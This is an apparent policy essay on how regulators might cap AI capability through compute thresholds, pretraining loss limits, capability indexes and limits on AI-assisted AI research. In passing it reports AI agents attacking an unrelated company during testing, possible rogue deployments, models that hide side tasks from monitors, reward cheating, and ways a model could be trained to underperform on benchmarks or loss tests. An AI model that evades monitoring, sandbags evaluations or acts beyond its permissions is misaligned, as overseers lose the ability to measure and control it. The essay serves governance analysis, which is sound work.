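Some invented numbers show how much the risk depends on capability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, a 1% chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and a 50% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 0.1%. If a more capable model raises the 1% to 50%, the risk becomes 5%, even though the other two figures are unchanged. To bring the risk back to 0.1%, monitoring could miss only 1% of attempts. It would probably miss more than before, since a more capable model should also be better at hiding.

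Neither alignment nor monitoring seems ready to compensate where inability arguments fail. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has conceded that monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable (The AI Downside, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'*, 2026). Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

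Limited capability may not provide protection for long. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR thought these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's permission, but could not make them very robust.

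In July, OpenAI agents under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an equally misaligned but more capable group could have caused catastrophic damage. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His worry is not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, a cap meant to preserve the argument that AI is unable to do this would have to take effect by 2027.

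### Withdrawing models or accepting safeguards

A regulator who required inability arguments for known biological weapons would have to withdraw Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and probably nearly every frontier model since. Some of these models might be harmless, because developers lose an inability argument once they can no longer rule out the danger, which may happen well before a model is dangerous. If the regulator also required inability arguments for cyberattacks, it would have to withdraw at least Astra and the models in the Mythos class, including the versions that defenders use to find flaws in their own software.

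Developers can withdraw models after release. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. But those models had been out for three days, so few users could have come to depend on them. Withdrawing models released over a year and a half would be far more disruptive, and it would not remove copies of models whose weights were already public.

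A regulator could instead leave the models in use and require safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers work somewhat like a cap for ordinary users, who get a weaker model's answer when they ask about a dangerous subject. But anyone who stole the weights would have the full model, so the regulator would also have to judge the developer's security and filters.

Where inability arguments still hold, a regulator can cap capability without taking anything away from current users. There is less reason now to expect companies to set such a cap on their own. Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the latest version of the company's scaling policy drops its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

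### One ceiling or several

A single cap that preserved every inability argument would have to sit below the dangerous capability that models reach most easily. That appears to be help with known biological weapons, so the cap would return the frontier to roughly where it was in early 2025. Even GPT-5, released in August 2025, would probably exceed it. People would lose newer models for programming, mathematics and other work unrelated to biology.

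Separate ceilings would let a regulator treat each danger according to the argument that still exists for it.

| Danger | What the ceiling would exclude | Effect on models now in use |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Withdraw most frontier models since May 2025, or require safeguards |
| New biological weapons | Replacing world-leading specialists | None, if Anthropic's assessment is right |
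| Cyberattacks | Hacking ability at the level of Mythos Preview | Withdraw the strongest models, or require safeguards |
| Automated AI research | A sustained doubling of AI progress, or replacing researchers | Probably none, but some models may be close |
| Loss of control | Evading oversight and sustaining a robust rogue deployment | None on METR's best guess, though the evidence is weak |

The most workable policy seems to be a mixed one, with safeguards for known biological weapons and cyberattacks and fixed capability ceilings for the other three dangers. Most current models could stay in use, but developers could not advance into the areas where they have the least to offer in place of an inability argument.

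Separate ceilings would give developers less freedom than the table suggests, because abilities tend to rise together. Training that makes a model better at programming will probably make it better at hacking and AI research too. A developer that reached the limit on AI research might have to stop improving its general-purpose models, even if they were far from being able to design new biological weapons. To continue, it would have to find a way to improve some abilities while holding others back, or build specialized models that lack the dangerous abilities.

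## Capping training compute

A model's abilities tend to rise together, so some proposals would limit all of them at once by limiting the computation used in training. Researchers measure this training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *Taking control* (2023) proposed banning the development of human-level general AI above one compute threshold and regulating it above a lower one. A November 2023 draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and the lower threshold at 10²¹.

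### Why compute came first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, would ideally cap capabilities rather than compute. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* warns that a dangerous model may by then be impossible to contain. Developers can, by contrast, calculate compute before training from the model's planned size and amount of data, and a regulator can check the running total during training.

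Compute also depends on physical equipment. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. ASML alone makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips. A government could therefore enforce a limit by dealing with a handful of large firms.

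Capability has risen with training compute. If developers keep their algorithms and data quality fixed, a model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as pretraining compute grows, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Scaling laws are less useful for setting a ceiling, because algorithms and data keep improving and nobody has a reliable way to infer dangerous abilities from prediction errors.

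### Estimating a training run

A common rule of thumb is that

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI gives the same figure, also based on the model's size and data.

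Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the total for Llama.

Outsiders who do not know a model's size can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so MIRI calculates that they would need 730 days at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At half speed, which is more realistic, they would need four years.

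When developers disclose neither kind of information, the estimates are much rougher. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and gives none for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3. A regulator enforcing a cap would need the developers' own records.

### The main proposals

The strictest limits are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI researchers wrote as a draft for negotiators. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about a million dollars. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. An international technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Developers would need no permission for runs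 below 10²² FLOP, which is about a week of computing on 16 H100s.

The draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. The drafters accept that nobody could stop people from using them, but think governments could prevent large modifications. The technical body could also allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

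MIRI thinks nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and it does not claim to know that 10²⁴ FLOP is the right limit. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff, where the right decision is to brake. It also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time better algorithms would have made a 10²⁴ FLOP model more capable. So it set the limit well below the frontier of 2025, even though it did not consider the models at that frontier dangerous in the relevant sense.

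Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and developers would have to report the compute of any model above 10²⁵. A second cap would limit how fast an AI system may compute while it is running to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. Aguirre set the first cap above the compute of any training run at the time of writing because the caps are a backstop against runaway superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption unless the limit is quite low. He relies on licensing to address that danger, along with strict legal liability for systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy.

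*A Narrow Path*, a plan associated with the campaign group ControlAI, aims to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes the plan as combining licenses for developers above certain compute thresholds with bans on dangerous capabilities such as AI self-improvement. Under a similar licensing system in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for governments, developers would need a license to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and data centers would need one to operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the capacity of about 100 H100s.

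A license requirement acts as a cap only when the regulator refuses to grant licenses. The brief's outright bans are based on what a model can do and apply to models of any size. They cover AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that improves other AI, and any system without a safety case showing that it won't use the capabilities of concern.

### Which models the limits would have stopped

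The table shows how each proposal would have applied to models that developers have already trained. The first two compute figures come from MIRI and the rest from Epoch AI.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | MIRI draft | ControlAI brief | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Banned | No training license | Allowed |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | Banned | No training license | Allowed |
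| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Banned | License needed | Allowed, with reporting |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Banned | License needed | Allowed, with reporting |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Banned | License needed | Allowed, with reporting |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Banned | License needed | Allowed, with reporting |

MIRI's limit would have stopped every model here, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Aguirre's would have stopped none of them.

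The effect of Aguirre's cap on the frontier at the end of 2026 is harder to predict. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the frontier had grown at that rate from Grok 4 in July 2025, it would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP within about five months. But a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing enough to estimate their compute, or they may have found better uses for their chips than bigger training runs.

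Neither cap is set at the level where inability arguments hold, which is unsurprising because both proposals are aimed at superintelligence. Anthropic's inability argument for known biological weapons lasted until Claude Opus 4. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate of that model's training compute is right, Aguirre's cap is nearly seven times higher, too high to have preserved the argument, and MIRI's is 150 times lower. A regulator who wanted to preserve the argument would have to choose a number between the two caps, with little evidence about where in that range the dangerous ability first appears.

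### Thresholds that only trigger duties

Existing laws use compute thresholds to impose duties on developers, but they don't limit the size of a training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one above 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning, and requires large developers of such models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, similarly required developers to register models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

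A threshold of this kind doesn't have to be as accurate as one for a ban. If it is too low, some developers of harmless models do unnecessary paperwork, whereas a ban set too low would stop them from training those models at all. The EU's threshold applied to only a handful of models when the Act passed, but Epoch AI had found 33 above it by mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu cites estimates that there will be hundreds within a few years. The European Commission can adjust the rules in response.

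A commenter on MIRI's post about its thresholds noted that they are far below any existing legal threshold, and suspected that legislators had chosen theirs for political feasibility. If so, the legal thresholds provide little guidance on where a ceiling should be.

### How well compute tracks danger

Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Epoch AI has some evidence of how loosely compute tracks capability. It estimated training compute from benchmark scores alone for models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. DeepSeek-V2 scored as if it had been trained with 4.6 times its actual compute. The link is probably looser across all models, because Epoch AI calibrated the method on relatively efficient models and left out reasoning models.

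Those were general benchmarks, and the connection to a particular danger is probably weaker. A FLOP limit would treat two models trained with the same amount of compute alike, even if one was trained on chemistry papers and laboratory protocols and the other on film scripts. Epoch AI found several video generators that probably exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, including OpenAI's Sora, but no publicly disclosed biology model that does. A cap at that level would probably have blocked Sora but allowed every publicly disclosed biology model, including any that might help design a pathogen. The MIRI draft could exempt a harmless large model, but a dangerous one below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. Aguirre suggests stricter treatment for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive, which requires a regulator to look at what the model does.

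Much of the debate concerns computation outside pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the move toward reasoning at the time of use undermines laws built around pretraining scale. Proposals differ in how much of this other computation they cover. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as training, but doesn't limit how long a permitted model may reason. Its post-training limit also applies to each run separately, so inspectors would have to watch for developers splitting a large run into smaller ones.

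Aguirre's accounting is broader. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a model's training compute includes all computation that could have affected it, such as the preparation of its data. If a developer spent 10²⁴ FLOP distilling Llama 3.1 405B into a smaller model, the smaller model would count as 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because its total includes the larger model's training. This prevents developers from using distillation to get around the cap. But the accounting leaves out trial models that developers examine and discard, even though they may learn a great deal from them. The cap on running speed is also unlikely to affect ordinary reasoning models, since one user's request takes a tiny fraction of 100,000 chips.

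Any fixed cap also becomes less protective as algorithms improve, so MIRI would restrict algorithmic research too, and Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap.

### A first filter or a ceiling

In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use compute thresholds as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer examination, then choose safeguards based on other evidence, such as capability tests. Sara Hooker argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too quickly for fixed thresholds to reduce risk reliably.

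The disagreement has continued. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts between August and October 2024. They generally agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes, but were divided over the role of training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* starts from the need for laws to identify which models warrant regulatory attention, and a rough measure may be good enough for that. Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects that even a trigger based on a model's compute becomes outdated quickly, partly because modern systems combine several models with other software. It prefers triggers based on the company, which would identify whom to supervise but would not limit what the company may build.

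The filter argument answers many of Hooker's objections, but it does not justify a ban. Later tests can clear a harmless model caught by a filter, but a ceiling on training compute leaves no model to test. MIRI adapted its general reasons for using FLOP thresholds from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report on the EU's AI Act, under which crossing a threshold leads to duties rather than a ban. The case for a ban also requires the premise that waiting for test results is too dangerous. Barnett and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments have to control how people run it, and limits on training matter less.

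That premise is strongest for abilities that could make a model hard to contain, such as automating AI research. It is weaker for help with known biological weapons, where developers already rely on safeguards. For those dangers, a compute threshold is more useful as a point where the developer must stop and get permission. The MIRI draft already includes a version of this between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where inspectors can examine the model during training. A regulator could apply the same procedure much closer to the frontier and use test results to decide whether training continues.

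## Capping pretraining loss or a capability score

A limit on training compute loosens whenever someone finds a way to train a better model with the same number of operations. Limits on the model itself avoid this problem. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. The main alternative is a capability index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number.

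### What pretraining loss measures

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss with the example sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next word. The tester repeats this for each word, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities.

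Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 10% after "I", "like" 40% after "I really", and "chocolate" 5% after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 2.07. A better model that gives "chocolate" 10%, with the other two unchanged, has a loss of 1.84. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. The first model's perplexity is 7.9 and the second's is 6.3. A perplexity of 7.9 means the model is about as uncertain as if there were eight equally likely words to choose from. Computer code is much more predictable than ordinary sentences, and a good model's loss on it can be below 1.

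The same calculation measures compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that, with logarithms to base 2, the sum for a whole text is the smallest number of bits that could store it, provided the reader has the same model to decode it. Pachocki's argument for using loss starts from this connection. He thinks the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a compressor on a very large amount of data, and that the other techniques mostly harness it.

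Loss falls when a developer uses more computing power or finds better algorithms or data. If a new technique let developers train equally good base models with a tenth of the computation, a compute cap would permit much stronger models, while a loss cap would be as strict as before. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), prefers loss to compute for this reason. But no one can tell from loss alone where an improvement came from, and Raschka would like OpenAI to plot its figures against training compute.

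Developers can also measure loss during pretraining and stop before crossing a limit. Kaplan notes that they can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A regulator could therefore act before a dangerous model exists, which was the main attraction of capping compute.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI has tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For models since GPT-3.5, it has measured this loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. Pachocki, the chief scientist, published the results for 13 models. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

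Most of that improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

Pachocki says the models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. He expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, although he does not know what they will be and concedes that developers may not be testing for them. At the rate since February, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

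Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a first limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. He did not give a number for the limit, and choosing one that preserved an inability argument would be hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, complained that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki himself listed the gap between loss and practical evaluations as a problem.

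Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Between those releases, OpenAI stopped relying on the argument that its models were too weak to help with biological weapons. A loss limit that allowed GPT-4 would probably also have allowed the model behind ChatGPT agent, so OpenAI could have complied with the limit throughout and still become unable to rely on that argument.

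### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan's first objection explains that history. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan compared several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
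| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses differed by only 0.002. Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Open-weight models show a similar pattern. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that their capability at a fixed loss has grown about half as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier.

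Reinforcement learning might be enough to reach the ability that most worries Pachocki and Kaplan. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build smarter AI without breaking the limit on loss.

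In 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite direction. Loss began to fall much faster, but capability indexes stayed on their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this happened because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. For now, a regulator could not safely infer either measure from the other.

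Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the number. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model trained never to write the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every Z in the test, so its loss would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. A developer could do this less conspicuously by training a model to give one token in every 100 a probability of one in a billion, which would raise its average loss by about 0.2. That is nearly as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5's loss to 0.76, and a little extra training might undo it.

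Companies usually try to make their models look as good as possible, so this is an unfamiliar kind of cheating, closer to sandbagging. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and also train the model briefly to see whether its loss drops. They expect auditors to notice flagrant cases. Other cases may be ambiguous, such as when a company switches to predicting several tokens at once for reasons unrelated to the limit.

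If a limit kept developers from improving pretraining, Kaplan expects that they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and warns that this "may be a more dangerous path", The Rupture Brief reports. The warning is plausible because a model can learn to earn its rewards in ways its developers did not intend, as in the cheating that METR found when it tested GPT-5. But developers were already expanding reinforcement learning with no limit in place, so the added danger depends on how much further a limit would push them.

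Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still think a limit on loss would be better than none, because it would slow development somewhat and later rules could cover post-training. This is a reasonable case for using a loss limit to slow developers down, but a weaker one for using it as a capability ceiling. An inability argument has to cover everything a developer could add to the base model, and a loss limit doesn't restrict those additions.

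### Making losses comparable

Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 225 for each. One model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, divides the passage into 250 tokens, and the other's divides it into 350. The first model then has a loss of 0.90 per token and the second has a loss of 0.64. The second would appear to be past Pachocki's window, even though it predicts the passage no better.

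David Manheim raised this problem on the day of Pachocki's post, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not difficult. Manheim answered that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave others to explain why the rule needs correcting.

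The OpenAI employees are right about the arithmetic. Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models in the example a loss of 0.225 nats per character, or about 0.32 bits. But a limit would need to use loss per character from the start, because Pachocki's figures, including the 0.68 to 0.70 window, are per token and mean little for a model with a different tokenizer.

Even OpenAI's own series may have this defect. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase relays a concern that the published figures may not be adjusted for the change. If the newer tokenizer uses fewer tokens for the same code, the figures would understate the progress between those two models.

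The philosopher Toby Ord worries more broadly that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. A newer model might do better on a small sample partly because its training data happened to resemble it. Measuring the same models on several large, unrelated collections of text would help settle the question.

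The choice of text also matters for comparisons between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' losses are falling but not the levels, because one company's code may be more repetitive. A result on code also may not carry over to other subjects. For this reason, Magnusson and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well models predict 546 kinds of English text and code. Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, presents evidence that researchers should not blindly trust perplexity when choosing between models.

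Applying the same limit to every developer would therefore require a shared test, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble fairly easily. The test would have to use text that no developer had trained on, measure loss per character, and give each model the same amount of preceding text, because predictions improve with context. The testers would also need each model as it was before post-training, a version that companies often do not release.

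Keeping the test secret would matter because a company that knew what kinds of text it contained could leave them out of its training data to stay under the ceiling. Training on the test, the usual way to cheat, would only bring the model closer to the limit. A test covering many subjects would discourage such omissions, since they would make the model worse at all of those subjects.

### How a capability index works

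Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts models on a single scale using their results on many benchmarks. It relies on item response theory, a statistical method also used to score exams, which jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty.

Epoch AI gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

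P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. For a question with a = 1 and b = 0, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly if its ability is 0, a 73% chance if it is 1, and an 88% chance if it is 2. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the recorded results.

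Models can be scored on one scale without all taking the same tests. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their results on B link A to C. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, notes that testers can estimate a score from any subset of the benchmarks. Old models that nobody runs any more can therefore be compared with new ones, even when the older benchmarks have become too easy.

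The raw abilities have no natural unit. Epoch AI scaled its mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match ECI. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and it may not represent the same amount of extra ability everywhere on the scale. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be as large as the step from 115 to 130. Equal drops in loss need not represent equal gains in ability either.

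Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method to produce the scores that Kaplan cites. Its version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so an Anthropic score of 149 is not equivalent to 149 on the public index. Outsiders also cannot recalculate Anthropic's scores.

### Using an index as a ceiling

A capability index reflects post-training because testers run the finished model, with its reasoning and tools. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that reasoning models had brought a sudden jump in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), followed by growth two to three times as fast as for other models. OpenAI's loss figures hardly changed during most of that period.

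The drawback of capping a capability score is that developers learn the score late. They can test unfinished versions during post-training and stop if the score gets too close to the limit, but by then they have already paid for the base model, which could be dangerous. A score can also rise after a model has passed, because someone writes better software for it or lets it reason for longer. Pretraining loss doesn't have this second problem, since the loss of a finished base model stays the same whatever its users do with it.

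A regulator would also have to decide how to treat uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Under a ceiling of 155, the model would pass on the central estimate but fail on the upper end of the interval. An inability argument requires the upper end to be below the ceiling, so Gemini 3 Pro should fail. Epoch AI has since moved ECI to a Bayesian model, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates. Such revisions improve the index but could also move an AI system across a legal limit when the system itself hasn't changed. Tying the ceiling to a named model, such as "no more capable than GPT-5", would reduce this problem, provided testers could still run that model.

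The larger problem is that a general score may not track the danger in question. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of its four measures, including ECI. But those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Two models with the same ECI could therefore differ a great deal in biology. A regulator that wanted to preserve an inability argument about new biological weapons would do better to build a separate index from biology tasks, or to use ECI only to decide which models to test on those tasks.

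A developer could lower its model's score in several ways. Because a subset of benchmarks is enough for an estimate, it could report only those on which the model is relatively weak. It could give the model less time to reason or poor tools, and present the result as a normal test. It could train the model to refuse some questions and count the refusals as failures. Or it could train the model to underperform whenever it recognizes a benchmark. If a model that should answer 88% of the questions correctly deliberately answers only 73% correctly, its estimated ability falls by a full unit in the formula above.

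These tricks are easier than distorting loss, because a tester has to decide how a model should attempt each task, whereas loss follows directly from the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed text. Manheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, except by a developer that deliberately sabotages its model's predictions. To cap an index, a regulator would need outside testers who choose the benchmarks, control the computing power and try seriously to get the model's best performance.

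| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer learns it | Before training, from its plans | During pretraining | After testing a usable model |
| Better pretraining algorithms | Missed | Included | Included |
| Post-training | Included in some proposals, but only as computation | Missed | Included |
| Comparing companies | Requires the same rules for counting | Requires the same text and a per-character score | Requires the same benchmarks and conditions |
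| Easy way to understate it | Leave out some of the computation | Spoil predictions of certain tokens | Test the model badly |

The measures are most useful together. A limit on loss could stop developers from training a much stronger base model, and a limit on a capability index could stop them from making an existing one dangerous. Kaplan also favors using several measures. oaoage reports that Anthropic will track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others and to keep working with outside evaluators.

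Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks any limit on the models themselves is a poor way to slow AI down, because developers would keep discovering better algorithms while they waited, and the slowdown would probably end if someone stole those discoveries. He would rather restrict the computing power companies use for AI research, or delay their use of new models. Without such restrictions, a developer whose best model is at the limit could have thousands of copies work on better training methods without changing the model's loss or index score.

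## Capping autonomy and the use of AI in AI research

A regulator can also limit what models may do. It could require human approval for certain actions, keep new models out of AI research for a while, or restrict how much computing power a company uses for that research.

Such limits leave the model as capable as before, so they cannot support an inability argument about it. A thief who took the weights could also ignore them. But they can slow AI research, so that frontier models take longer to reach the abilities at which inability arguments fail.

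### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI development work in August 2026, but this figure does not measure how much faster the company's models are improving, which METR tried to determine. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

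The estimate is uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

If the doubling is real, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. If the two used to contribute equally and compute grows as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter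 equally and the computing power is fixed, research output rises only with the square root of labor, so the speed-up requires four to nine times as much labor. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

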